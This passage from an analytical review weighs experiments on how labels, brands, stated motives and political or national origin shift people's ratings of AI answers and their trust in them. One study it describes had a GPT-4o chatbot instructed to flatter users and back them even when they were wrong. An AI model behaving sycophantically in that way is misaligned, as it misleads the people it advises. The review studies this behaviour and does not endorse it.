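The pattern of individual votes doesn't show which reading is right either. In about 42% of 48,864 votes with an overall winner, the winner took all four qualities, or took three and tied on the other. Both readings predict such sweeps. In another 41%, the winner led on some qualities and tied on the rest. In the remaining 17%, participants gave at least one quality to the model they had rejected overall, so any halo is incomplete. These participants were slightly less keen to use their chosen model again (4.27 out of 5, against 4.52 after a sweep), which suggests that they had noticed a real trade-off and weren't clicking at random.

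Ties give a stronger reason to doubt that one impression decides every rating. Petrova and colleagues found that participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, but an overall tie in only 10%. Participants therefore often preferred one model without rating it more trustworthy. If a halo effect determined every rating, they would have favored the same model on trust too.

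Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become similarly safe, or that ordinary conversations rarely reveal differences in trustworthiness. Most participants were looking for information, and a chat about sport or cooking gives a model few chances to behave badly. The tie option may also hide a weak halo effect, because someone who trusts their favorite only slightly more can still choose "tie". Participants also didn't see the models' names. Names might affect trust more than any other rating, since the conversation provides so little other evidence, but HUMAINE has no labelled group to test that.

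The project's pilot study suggests that people find it hard to separate some qualities even when they have more options. In it, 514 Americans each did six everyday tasks with different models and rated the models on 30 scales. The researchers expected five underlying qualities, but their analysis estimated the correlation between task effectiveness and reasoning at 1.006. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so this estimate means that the analysis could not tell the two qualities apart from the ratings. Trust and safety were somewhat easier to distinguish from the rest. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) describes the same difficulty in earlier research on generated text, where scores for separate criteria such as fluency and adequacy were correlated.

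Merging two scales isn't always an error, since someone planning a week of meals may see effectiveness and reasoning as nearly the same thing. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings* points out that a halo can make ratings more accurate when the overall impression is a good guide to the specific quality. The halo becomes a problem when an answer is good in one way and bad in another, such as a charming answer that is wrong.

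### A halo from the answer itself

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides better evidence of a halo than HUMAINE's correlations do. In its experiment, crowdworkers checked AI answers for a list of errors. Some of the answers were decoys the model had written for a different prompt. A decoy is obviously irrelevant, but a true statement is still true under the wrong question. Workers were told this explicitly and asked to judge each kind of error separately.

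The crowdworkers correctly marked the decoys as irrelevant. They also marked them as less factual and more likely to contradict themselves, although changing the prompt could not have made them so. The bad impression did not spread to the ratings for repetition or formatting. Factual errors and contradictions take effort to check, whereas anyone can see at a glance whether a list repeats itself. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people quickly decided the answer was bad and then assumed that it contained more errors. Some may have misunderstood "factual" to mean "correct as an answer to this question", despite the instructions.

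No label told the crowdworkers anything about the source. The impression came from the answer, so blind grading would not have prevented it.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. Crowdworkers reported factual errors less often in the authoritative answers (2.2%) than in the cautious ones (7.1%). But when the researchers carefully checked a sample, they found errors more often in the authoritative answers (24.6%) than in the cautious ones (12.5%).

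The study compared different texts rather than holding the answer fixed, and the researchers who did the checking knew what they were testing. The models are also long out of date. But Prolific found a milder version of the same preference in its much newer data. The model whose confidence better matched the evidence was slightly less likely to win, with its odds falling by about 9% for each standard deviation of advantage in calibration.

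A grader impressed by a confident tone may check the facts less carefully. A source label could start the same process before the grader starts reading.

### The Nobel laureate and the novice

Peer review, in which researchers judge a paper for a journal, is the closest human parallel to experts grading AI answers. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested peer review with a finance paper by two authors from the same university. They were Vernon Smith, a winner of the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics whose work had been cited about 54,000 times, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42 citations.

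A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. In the main comparison, the invitation named no author, and reviewers who agreed then received a manuscript with only Smith's name, only Inoua's name or no name. The text was otherwise identical, and nobody could find the real authors by searching for the paper online. Under Smith's name, 23% of reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 48% with no name and 65% under Inoua's name. The shares who wanted to accept the paper or ask for only minor changes were 59%, 24% and 10%, respectively.

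The rejection rate was 42 points higher under Inoua's name than under Smith's. Compared with showing no name, Smith's name lowered the rate by 25 points, a bonus for prominence, and Inoua's raised it by 17, a penalty for obscurity. Reviewers who saw no name may still have guessed at the author, but presumably few guessed a Nobel laureate.

Reviewers also rated their agreement with six statements about the paper, including that its information was new, that the data supported its conclusions and that its figures and tables were appropriate. Smith's name produced better ratings than no name on all six. Inoua's name produced significantly worse ratings than no name on the three statements listed here. Reviewers could judge the figures directly, so it is hard to explain the whole difference as a sensible inference from Smith's record.

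Huber and colleagues think a halo is the most plausible explanation, but they acknowledge that they cannot test it with their data. Smith's name may have improved the reviewers' general impression, which then spread to the six ratings, or it may have affected each rating separately. The gap between the two authors might also partly reflect racial bias, since Inoua is dark-skinned and Smith is light-skinned.

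The experiment also included groups in which the invitation itself named the author. Researchers who answered the invitation accepted it 38.5% of the time when it named Smith and 28.5% of the time when it named Inoua. Of those who agreed to review Inoua's paper knowing his name, 52% recommended rejection, compared with 65% of those who learned it later. A label can therefore change who does the grading as well as what grades they give. A similar effect is likely when graders can choose which AI models to review.

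This was a single paper in one field, and the reviewers knew they were taking part in research on peer review. Other evidence suggests that a less striking label may have very little effect on ratings. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts. Within each discipline, the abstract stayed the same while the author's university and country changed. Across all six disciplines, any effect on the ratings was probably no larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction.

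The two results are compatible. A university's name gives much less information about an author than a Nobel Prize does, and the scientists in the second study read only an abstract and made no real decision about it. If AI labels work similarly, the name of a famous model could change grades a good deal, while a vague description of its maker would have little effect. Smith's name gave reviewers information about his ability and standing but not about his honesty or kindness, so the experiment can't show whether a moral reputation would have the same effect.

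## Does describing an AI's motives or ability change how people rate it?

Researchers can test whether a moral reputation changes ratings by introducing the same chatbot to people as good or bad. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) did this with a mental health companion, which they presented as caring, manipulative or without motives.

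### A caring or manipulative chatbot

Zewe's *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 310 people each talked to an AI companion for about half an hour to decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. According to Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot*, the researchers told one group that it was an ordinary text completion program, another that its training had given it empathy, and a third that it would be nice to them only to sell a service. About half talked to a chatbot built on the language model GPT-3, and the rest to a version of ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows simple rules.

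The supplementary tables to *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (2023) give average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. These are the results for the 160 people who used GPT-3, with a p-value for the difference among the three groups:

| Statement about the chatbot | No motives | Manipulative | Caring | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is trustworthy | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 | 0.0005 |
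| It is empathetic | 4.15 | 3.88 | 5.24 | 0.0004 |
| It gave effective mental health advice | 3.65 | 3.58 | 4.52 | 0.019 |
| It was generally helpful | 4.24 | 4.50 | 4.96 | 0.13 |
| It often said things that did not make sense | 2.89 | 2.88 | 2.57 | 0.57 |

Describing the chatbot's motives affected more than its moral ratings. People who expected a caring chatbot rated its advice almost a point higher than people who expected a manipulative one, a standardized difference of about 0.5. The groups did not differ reliably in their ratings of how often it talked nonsense, which is easier to notice than the quality of advice.

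The manipulative description lowered trust compared with the neutral one, which gave the AI no motives, but it had almost no effect on how people rated the advice. Protzko and Schooler found the opposite imbalance in judgments of people, where a terrible history lowered the credit for a good deed much more than a good history raised it. One explanation is that many people didn't believe the manipulative description. Zewe reports that 88% of people given the caring description accepted it, as did 79% of those given the neutral one, but only 44% of those given the manipulative one. Ruby Liu, one of the researchers, suggests that being warned about the AI prompted people to form their own opinion.

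People who came away thinking that GPT-3 was manipulative rated its advice at 2.13, compared with 4.73 among those who thought it was caring. This gap is almost three times as large as the gap between the groups given the two descriptions. But the researchers asked about the chatbot's motives after the conversation, so someone who had a bad conversation might have concluded that the chatbot was manipulative. The gap is therefore not a reliable measure of the effect of believing the description.

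Describing ELIZA as caring or manipulative had no detectable effect on trust, which averaged 1.83 in the caring group and 2.02 in the manipulative group (p = 0.78). But people who decided for themselves that ELIZA was caring rated its trustworthiness at 3.13, while those who decided it was manipulative rated it at 1.35. Beliefs about motives can therefore correlate with ratings even when the description has changed neither.

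Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that descriptions have a stronger effect when the AI is more sophisticated. That may be right, but the effect may also have been weaker for ELIZA because it was a very poor companion. All three groups rated its advice between 1.09 and 1.26, so a bad description had almost no room to lower the rating. A good description could have raised it, but participants strongly agreed that ELIZA repeated itself and talked nonsense, and a description was unlikely to outweigh that.

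### How expectations changed the conversation

Participants in this experiment all used the same system, but they did not all read the same answers. GPT-3 writes each reply by continuing the conversation so far, so a hostile message tends to get a different reply from a friendly one. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which users' beliefs affect their messages, the messages affect the replies, and the replies then seem to confirm the beliefs.

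The researchers looked for this loop by scoring how positive each message was with two automatic tools. Among people who thought GPT-3 was manipulative, both sides' messages became more negative over the conversation, according to both tools. The evidence for a positive loop is weaker. Among people who thought GPT-3 was caring, its messages became more positive according to one tool (p = 0.039), but the trend fell just short of significance with the other (p = 0.06). Users' messages showed no upward trend with either tool.

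All of these trends were slight. The strongest correlation between a message's place in the conversation and its tone was −0.18. The analysis also grouped people by what they believed afterwards, not by the description they were randomly assigned, so an unpleasant conversation may have caused the belief rather than resulted from it. Conversations with ELIZA showed no sign of either spiral.

If the loop is real, the people who expected a caring chatbot may have received better advice, so their higher ratings may have been partly accurate. Researchers could check by showing the saved conversations to new graders who don't know about the descriptions. If these graders also preferred the caring group's conversations, the description must have changed the answers. If they saw no difference, the original ratings would look much more like a label effect.

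### Warnings about a chatbot's character

A much larger experiment described the AI truthfully. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a sycophantic chatbot, which flatters users and agrees with them even when they are wrong. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o with hidden instructions to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw no label, and the rest saw one of three banners above the chat. The mildest said only that the chatbot was an AI, the second also warned that it might agree with them when they were wrong, and the most severe added that such agreement harms people's relationships and well-being.

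The plain AI label made no detectable difference to any rating. The warning about sycophancy lowered moral trust in the chatbot (d = −0.18) and trust in its performance (d = −0.11). The most severe warning had similar effects and also lowered the rated quality of the responses (d = −0.14). Neither warning made people feel less understood or cared for.

These effects are far smaller than those in the mental health study. Saying that a chatbot "may agree with" its user is a milder accusation than saying that it is trying to make a sale, and it may not bother someone who enjoys the agreement. The mental health study also had only about 50 people in each GPT-3 group, so its estimates are much less precise.

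The warnings did not reliably change how right people thought they were in the conflict, or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The estimated effects on how right people felt were −0.08 and −0.09, smaller than the 0.15 that Ibrahim and colleagues had set in advance as the smallest effect that would matter. But the margins of error reached about −0.2, so a modest benefit remains possible. Still, people can rate a chatbot lower because of its character and keep taking its advice.

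Describing an AI as immoral seems to lower ratings of its morality more than ratings of its competence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) found the same pattern when it tested an interface that shows users an AI's manipulative tactics. The interface lowered ratings of how ethical the AI was by 0.85 standard deviations and ratings of how capable it was by 0.52. The AI really was manipulating people, so participants were responding to evidence of its behavior as well as to a description of it. Participants also trusted AI in general less afterward, whether or not they had used the interface.

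This spread from moral ratings to competence looks like a halo effect, but some of it may be reasonable. An adviser who agrees with everything you say gives worse advice, so a true warning about sycophancy is also information about the quality of the advice. To rule out this explanation, researchers would need to give people identical answers and vary only what they hear about the AI's moral character. I have not found such an experiment, although one may exist.

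### Overselling and underselling a model

Companies describe their models' abilities far more often than their motives, and experiments on ability have clearer measures of whether the description was accurate. In the most detailed of these experiments, Morabito and colleagues showed people landing pages that overstated, matched or understated the ability of the model they were about to use.

Before using the model, people who had read an overstated description rated it 4.21 out of 5 for usefulness and ease of use, compared with 3.96 among those who had read an understated one (d = 0.43). Their average ratings of its intelligence, on a seven-point scale, were 5.46 and 4.79 (d = 0.66). Most of the gap in intelligence ratings came from the understated description, as people who had read an accurate one gave an average of 5.33.

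Morabito and colleagues are inconsistent about when participants saw the landing page. Their account of the procedure places the first questionnaires before the page, in which case the page could not have caused the gap in intelligence ratings. Elsewhere, they say that participants saw the page first. That is probably what happened, because random assignment alone would very rarely produce a gap this large (p = 0.0009).

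After the three tasks, the oversold group had lowered its ratings and the undersold group had raised them. Morabito and colleagues say the gap between the groups narrowed but did not fully close, and they base their claim that people still rate "the pitch" on this remaining gap. But they do not report its size or test whether it differs from zero. They tested how much each person's rating changed, which shows that the groups' ratings moved closer together but not how far apart they ended up.

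The final ratings are hard to compare because the two groups used different mixes of models. The researchers could not oversell the strongest models or undersell the weakest ones, so two-thirds of the undersold group used one of the strongest models and nobody in the oversold group did. The gap in ratings may have narrowed partly because the undersold group had better models. If the oversold group still gave higher ratings at the end, it did so after using weaker models, and the effect of the description would be larger than the gap suggests. A regression that controlled for the actual model did find that the more a description exaggerated, the more people lowered their ratings after use.

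The finding that descriptions did not affect the quality of the finished work depends on scores from GPT-5. By these scores, stronger models led to better work (β = 0.44, p = 0.0006), but a more flattering description did not significantly improve it (β = 0.14, p = 0.28). The scores had a correlation of only about 0.30 with the average scores from human raters. The human raters agreed with each other no better, which isn't surprising when judging how funny an acronym is. For work done with GPT models, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant. The scores were good enough to detect differences between models, but they could have missed a small effect of the description.

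The noisy scores also weaken another of the paper's main findings. People's performance did not predict whether their opinion of the model rose or fell, but opinions rose strongly among people who said the model had exceeded their expectations (β = 0.47 for usefulness and 0.50 for intelligence). Morabito and colleagues conclude that people's experience, rather than their output, drives their opinions. But a poor measure of output would hide much of any real relationship between output and opinion. Saying that a model exceeded expectations is also close to saying that one's opinion of it has risen, even though the researchers measured the two on separate scales and at different times.

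Descriptions did affect how people worked, mainly in the acronym task. Participants to whom the model was oversold submitted acronyms about twice as close to the model's wording as those from participants to whom it was undersold (0.32 against 0.17, where 1 is identical). People who believed they had a strong model seem to have accepted more of what it wrote. The effect may have been larger in this task because it was open-ended, or because everyone did it last and the effects of the description had built up over the session.

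Morabito and colleagues made six comparisons between groups before use but did not correct their p-values for the number of tests. A standard correction for six tests would require p to be below about 0.008. The gap in intelligence would meet that threshold, but the gap in usefulness (p = 0.029) would not. The landing page also used real model names such as GPT-5, so a brand's reputation may account for some of the effect.

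### When high expectations backfire

An earlier experiment found that a modest description can produce better ratings. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) asked people to plan a holiday with a chatbot and told them the chatbot was modeled after a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant. These metaphors combined high or low competence with high or low warmth.

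Trained customer-support workers typed the chatbot's replies, using a database of flights and hotels. They did not know which metaphor the participant had seen, so they could not favor one over another. Their performance was also reliably good, which avoided one problem with using a real model. The researchers dropped 13 participants who suspected that a person was typing the replies. The workers could still respond to differences in what participants wrote, but the researchers analyzed the words used in the conversations and found no significant differences between the groups.

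Before the conversation, people expected the chatbot to be easier to use if a metaphor described it as competent (3.10 out of 5) than if one described it as incompetent (2.41). After the conversation, they rated the chatbot described as incompetent easier to use (4.02 against 3.58, a standardized difference of about 0.5). People who had expected less of the chatbot were also more willing to keep using it (4.25 against 3.42).

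Khadpe and colleagues explain this with two older theories about expectations. Assimilation theory holds that people adjust what they perceive to fit what they expected, so high expectations produce high ratings. Contrast theory holds that people judge an experience by how far it differs from what they expected, so high expectations make the same performance look worse. The results for competence support contrast theory.

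Ratings from people given the competent metaphor also rose after use, from 3.10 to 3.58. On average, the chatbot exceeded both groups' expectations, and it did so by more for people told to expect a toddler or a teenager. The experiment is therefore better evidence that low expectations help a good system than that high expectations hurt a bad one.

In a second study, the researchers described the chatbot using five metaphors ranging from a toddler to a trained professional, with about 20 people for each. Only the toddler had a clear advantage. People's willingness to keep using it averaged 4.42, compared with 3.35 for the professional, and the four more competent metaphors did not differ significantly from one another. A slightly modest description may therefore gain very little. A third study found that modest descriptions made people less interested in trying the chatbot. Among 80 people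 who read the descriptions without using it, interest averaged 2.95 for competent metaphors and 1.5 for incompetent ones.

Warmth had different effects from competence. People were more willing to cooperate with a chatbot described with a warm metaphor (4.23 against 3.85), and they wrote more to it. Warmth did not affect how usable they found it or whether they wanted to keep using it. Warmth is the closest thing to moral character in the study, and these results suggest that a kindly persona can make people friendlier towards a system without changing how well they think it works. Describing the AI as caring did raise ratings of its advice in the mental health study, but warmth is arguably part of good emotional support and has little to do with finding a cheap flight.

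### When expectations pull and when they push

The simple model of a grade in the first section includes assimilation but not contrast. Adding a second weight, c, for contrast gives

grade = quality + (w − c) × (expectation − quality)

Suppose again that an answer deserves 60 and that w is 0.3. If c is 0.1, a grader who expected 80 gives 64 and a grader who expected 40 gives 56. If c is 0.5, the first grader gives 56 and the second gives 64. When w and c are equal, the label has no effect on the average grade, even though expectations influence every grader. A study may therefore find no label effect because two influences cancel out.

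The size of the gap between expectation and performance doesn't seem to be enough to explain why one weight is larger than the other. Khadpe and colleagues found the strongest contrast when people expected the least. Sun, Dillion and colleagues, however, found that larger gaps distorted judgments more and that higher expectations still led to better ratings.

A more promising explanation is how easily people can judge the quality for themselves. In the holiday task, people found out whether the chatbot could answer their questions and find a suitable trip. The effectiveness of a chatbot's mental health advice is much harder to judge, and there people's ratings moved towards the description they were given. The ELIZA results hint at the same explanation. ELIZA's failures were obvious, and people who expected it to care about them reported more frustration (14.4 out of 20) than those who expected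 manipulation (11.4). With GPT-3, the caring description produced no such frustration. However, frustration was one of many outcomes the researchers tested, so the frustration result (p = 0.028) could easily be due to chance.

The question people are asked also matters. Someone deciding whether to keep using a service will naturally compare it with what they hoped for. A grader judging whether a paragraph is accurate has less reason to do so, and may rely on the source's reputation for what they can't check. Khadpe and colleagues asked about the experience of using the chatbot rather than the quality of particular answers, so their result may not apply to graders.

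No single experiment here varied how easy the answer was to check or compared these kinds of question, so both explanations are guesses from studies that differ in many other ways. If they are right, reviewers will be more generous to a famous model when they can't verify its answers. But if they run its code and it crashes, they might judge the model more harshly than an unknown one that failed in the same way.

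### How the text appears and how people talk about AI

People can also form an impression of a system without any description of its motives or ability. Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, tested whether the way text appears on the screen changes what people think of it. Their 297 participants imagined they were writing stories or business documents and asked an AI to continue ten passages. The researchers prepared the continuations in advance and varied only how the letters appeared: in order at 160, 600 or 6,000 words a minute, or backwards or in random order at 600. Participants gave their ratings once the whole text was visible.

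The researchers randomly assigned passages to styles, so differences in the writing could not explain the results. Style affected judgments of quality, although the researchers had predicted it would not. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average quality rating was 0.96 for text shown at medium speed, 0.82 at fast speed and 0.61 in random order. Trust in the AI followed a similar pattern, but did not differ significantly among the three ordinary speeds. Some participants inferred a character from the timing. One thought slow text gave the illusion that the computer was using more power and so giving a more accurate response.

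An imagined character probably doesn't explain most of the effect on quality. People found the slow AI more human than the fast one, yet they rated the quality of its text about the same. Comfort changed most, averaging 1.09 at the medium speed and −0.31 when letters appeared in random order. Watching letters appear all over a paragraph is irritating, and the irritation may have lowered the ratings of the text. The difference in rated quality between the medium and fast speeds was also small (d of about 0.17), so the speed of an ordinary chatbot is unlikely to change grades much.

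The words that journalists and companies use for AI seem to matter even less. Critics worry that anthropomorphic language, which attributes human abilities to machines, gives people a false idea of what AI can do. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had Americans read articles about language models or recommendation systems. One version of an article said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them.

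Before and after the reading, the researchers asked participants about five topics, including who is responsible when AI causes harm and whether AI will replace human workers. They drew 13 outcomes from the answers, some overlapping, and analyzed them with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, so it can provide evidence that an effect is absent. When the researchers combined the data for the two technologies, the evidence favored no difference between the wordings on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, they found weak evidence that the wording affected one outcome, which concerned whether AI will match human teachers.

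These null results are fairly convincing because the experiment could detect a change in opinion. Another 97 people thought AI's effect on society was less positive after reading articles about its catastrophic risks. Hou and colleagues conclude that readers respond more to what a text claims than to its style. They also cite two earlier studies in which anthropomorphic or trust-related wording had no overall effect on how people judged AI products.

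Participants in this experiment gave opinions about AI in general and did not grade any answers. They also read for only one session, so the study can't rule out a gradual effect from years of hearing that computers think. But a specific claim, such as that a chatbot cares about its users or is the most capable in its family, looks much more likely to change ratings than a humanlike verb.

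## Do a model's brand, politics or country change how its answers are received?

Most people encounter an AI model under a brand name, and consumer researchers were measuring how brands affect opinions of identical products long before chatbots existed. In *Influence of Beer Brand Identification on Taste Perception* (1964), Allison and Uhl gave 326 regular beer drinkers several brands to try at home. In the first week the bottles had no labels, and people rated all the beers about the same, including their usual brand. A week later they drank the same beers with labels, gave them higher ratings, and preferred their usual brand.

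In *Marketing Actions Can Modulate Neural Representations of Experienced Pleasantness* (Plassmann, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2008), twenty people sipped wine in a brain scanner after seeing its supposed price. They liked the same wine better when told it cost $90 a bottle than when told it cost $10, and the higher price also increased activity in a part of the brain associated with pleasure. When they tasted the wines again weeks later without prices, the difference disappeared.

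Both experiments kept the product the same and included a tasting without labels, controls that many studies of AI lack. Their results are harder to apply to AI, though. Someone who enjoys a wine more because it is priced at $90 really does get more pleasure from it, but an answer about tax law doesn't become more accurate because a famous company's model wrote it. A chatbot's replies also depend on what the user writes, whereas the drinker has no effect on the beer.

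A political label can raise one reader's expectations of a model and lower another's. If readers are evenly divided, their grading errors cancel out and the average grade doesn't change, so researchers have to analyze each party's grades separately.

### Grok and Perplexity as fact-checkers

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has a reputation for conservative politics. On Musk's social network X, users can ask whether a post is true by tagging Grok or a bot from the AI search company Perplexity. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected almost 1.7 million such requests in English from February to September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of people who asked Perplexity.

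The researchers also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the bots' fact-checks changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When participants knew which model had written a fact-check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's but not to Perplexity's.

If participants read the same fact-checks with and without the name, as this comparison suggests, then they were divided by Grok's reputation rather than its prose. That would make this the closest of the political studies here to a fixed-answer experiment. The Perplexity result suggests that an AI's name divides people only if it already means something to them politically. Republicans may have believed Grok more once they saw its name, or Democrats may have believed it less, but the split between the parties doesn't show which.

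Neither reaction would have much basis in the bots' accuracy. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok's bot agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, a negligible difference for a sample that small. The human fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time. On posts that both bots had checked, the bots agreed with each other 52.6% of the time, and 13.6% of the time one called a claim true and the other called it false, so at least one of them was wrong fairly often.

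### Warnings that ChatGPT favors the other party

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison stated a political leaning outright, where a name only hints at one. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that conflict with the consensus among academic economists, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person then had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which had instructions to talk them out of the belief without making up evidence.

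Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw a blank screen, and another quarter read that AI systems in general can be biased. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party, so Republicans read about a liberal skew and Democrats about a conservative one. Half of these people also read about Sam Altman, the head of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the other party. Democrats read, for example, that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund.

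On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points among people who had seen the blank screen. It fell by only 0.86 points among those who had read about both the training data and Altman, a 28% smaller persuasive effect (margin of error 16% to 40%). The text about training data alone reduced the effect by 23%, which is close enough to 28% that the material on Altman may have added nothing. The general warning about bias made no detectable difference.

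ChatGPT therefore lost influence when people read that it favored the other side, but not when they read only that it might be biased. The effect did not differ significantly between Republicans and Democrats, and it appeared whether or not the mistaken belief fitted the participant's own party. In the blank-screen group, 34.4% of people gave up the belief completely, compared with 22.1% of those who read the strongest warning.

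This was a same-system experiment, so the text of the conversations could vary. People who had read the strongest warning wrote more, and an AI grader that compared the transcripts judged these people more argumentative, though not more dismissive. Some of the drop in persuasion may therefore be due to differences in the conversations themselves.

The sycophancy warnings in the previous section lowered trust in a chatbot without reliably reducing its influence. Perhaps a warning's effect depends on what it accuses the chatbot of. People who are warned that a chatbot opposes their politics may have more reason to argue with it than people who are warned that it flatters them.

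### Fact-checkers with a political slant

Unlike the short warning, a chatbot's actual politics mostly made little difference in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), which tested two partisan chatbots built for the study.

Both bots ran on GPT-5.1 and searched the web before answering. The first searched left-leaning news outlets and had instructions to reflect left-leaning principles, and the second did the same with conservative outlets and principles. Each reply began with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable. The researchers did not tell participants that either bot was biased, but they named some of each bot's sources, such as MSNBC for the first and Fox News for the second. Citations also appeared in blue or red according to the outlet's politics.

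In the first experiment, 412 people rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5. They then checked four with a left-leaning bot and four with a right-leaning one, and rated all eight again. In the second, 293 people chose one of the bots and used it for all eight headlines. Most liberals (88.8%) chose the left-leaning bot, and most conservatives (64.2%) chose the right-leaning one.

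When a bot correctly confirmed a true headline, trust in the headline rose by 0.93 points in the first experiment and 1.09 in the second. When it correctly rejected a false one, trust fell by 0.78 and 0.85. The distance that participants saw between the bot's politics and their own made no reliable difference for false headlines. For true headlines, trust rose less when the bot seemed politically distant, but only in the first experiment and only when the headline was also far from the participant's politics.

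He and colleagues measured that difference using Cliff's delta, which was 0.27 for bots that seemed fairly close compared with bots that seemed distant. This means that if we pick one change in trust at random from each group, the probability that the closer bot's change is larger exceeds the probability that it is smaller by 27 percentage points. The penalty is real but applies to a narrow set of cases.

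People also followed the bots' wrong verdicts. When a bot called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about a point in both experiments, roughly as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. The verdict affected trust far more than the bot's politics did.

These experiments cannot isolate the effect of a label, because the two bots wrote different answers from different sources. The right-leaning bot was also somewhat less accurate on true headlines (80% to 86% correct, against 88% to 91%), and participants rated the headlines rather than the fact-checks. Still, the results contrast sharply with those of the warnings about ChatGPT. Nobody warned these participants that a bot was working against their party. The bots also had to cite a fact-checking site such as Snopes where they could, and readers can check a claim about a headline more easily than an argument about trade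 deficits.

### The same model as American and as Chinese

In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) expected Americans to resist a Chinese chatbot's arguments. They told 403 adults, from a sample chosen to resemble the US population, about a new model. Some read that it was DiscoveryAI, from an American company, and others that it was ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one. Both groups talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

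Over three rounds, the chatbot argued against the participant's position on one of two claims. The political claim was that some government surveillance is necessary for national security, and the non-political one was that social media makes people stupid. Participants' average position moved from 25.41 to 35.78 on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers are closer to the chatbot's side. The size of the shift did not differ reliably between the two countries (p = 0.302).

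A result like this can mean only that a study was too small, so Liu and colleagues also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out any difference larger than a set margin. The data ruled out a standardized difference larger than 0.28 (p = 0.037), and a Bayes factor favored no difference by about twelve to one.

The transcripts showed the same pattern. GPT-5.5 scored the position taken in each of the 1,209 messages from participants, without knowing which country the participants had read about. Participants in both groups moved towards the chatbot's position at the same pace and conceded points about equally often. Only 10 messages disparaged the chatbot or its origin, 4 sent to the American model and 6 to the Chinese one.

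The label made one reliable difference. Before the conversation, participants had less human-like trust in the Chinese model than in the American one (d = 0.26, p = 0.009), meaning they were less inclined to think it cared about people and had integrity. They trusted its competence just as much. After the conversation, they did not rate it as significantly less objective, although the equivalence test for objectivity narrowly failed.

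This is a careful null result, and inattention is unlikely to explain it, because the researchers excluded the 40 people who could not remember what they had read about the model. But the study could still have missed a smaller effect. The published statistics imply that individual shifts in attitude had a standard deviation of about 18 points, so the margin of 0.28 standard deviations is about 5 points, or almost half of the average shift. The equivalence test on attitudes therefore rules out a label that halves a chatbot's persuasive effect, but not one that cuts it by 28%, or about 3 points. The Bayes factor has a similar weakness, because it compares no difference with a range of effects that includes large ones.

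The transcripts allow a tighter margin of 0.20. However, an AI grader produced the scores, and they only modestly matched participants' own reports of how far they had moved. This is also another experiment in which both groups used the same system but the text was not fixed, because participants talked to GPT-4o live. The similar transcripts suggest, though, that the two groups had similar conversations.

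The findings on the Chinese label and the warnings about ChatGPT may therefore not conflict. If they do, Liu and colleagues suspect the reason is that Americans feel more immediate hostility towards the other party than towards China, which may seem distant. The wording could also explain the difference, because the warnings accused ChatGPT of bias, whereas the introduction to ZhengheAI called it state-of-the-art and praised Chinese innovation. China also has no obvious stake in whether Americans think social media makes people stupid, so a Chinese chatbot that argued about Taiwan would be a harder test of whether the label matters.

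### Why trust, ratings and persuasion can move separately

The Chinese label lowered one kind of trust and had no detectable effect on persuasion. By contrast, the strongest warning about ChatGPT lowered general trust in AI chatbots by only 0.10 standard deviations, but it reduced persuasion by 0.22 and participants' ratings of how persuasive ChatGPT had been by 0.31.

These measures involve different tasks. People asked whether they trust a source have little except its label to go on before a conversation. When they rate an answer, they judge what the source said. Persuasion depends partly on whether people can think of a good reply, and they may be unable to think of one even if they dislike the speaker.

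An effect on trust also produces a smaller effect on persuasion. Suppose a label lowers trust by 0.26 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of lost trust reduces persuasion by 0.2 standard deviations. The label then reduces persuasion by 0.26 × 0.2, or about 0.05 standard deviations. An experiment with 403 people would very rarely detect an effect that small.

More trust may not always mean more persuasion. Among people who discussed surveillance with the supposedly Chinese model, those who trusted its competence more moved further towards its view (β = 0.24), but those with more human-like trust moved less (β = −0.28). Liu and colleagues suggest, only as a hypothesis, that people who see a foreign AI as sincere may think it is sincerely loyal to its makers. They found the pattern in only one of four groups, after their planned analysis produced no findings.

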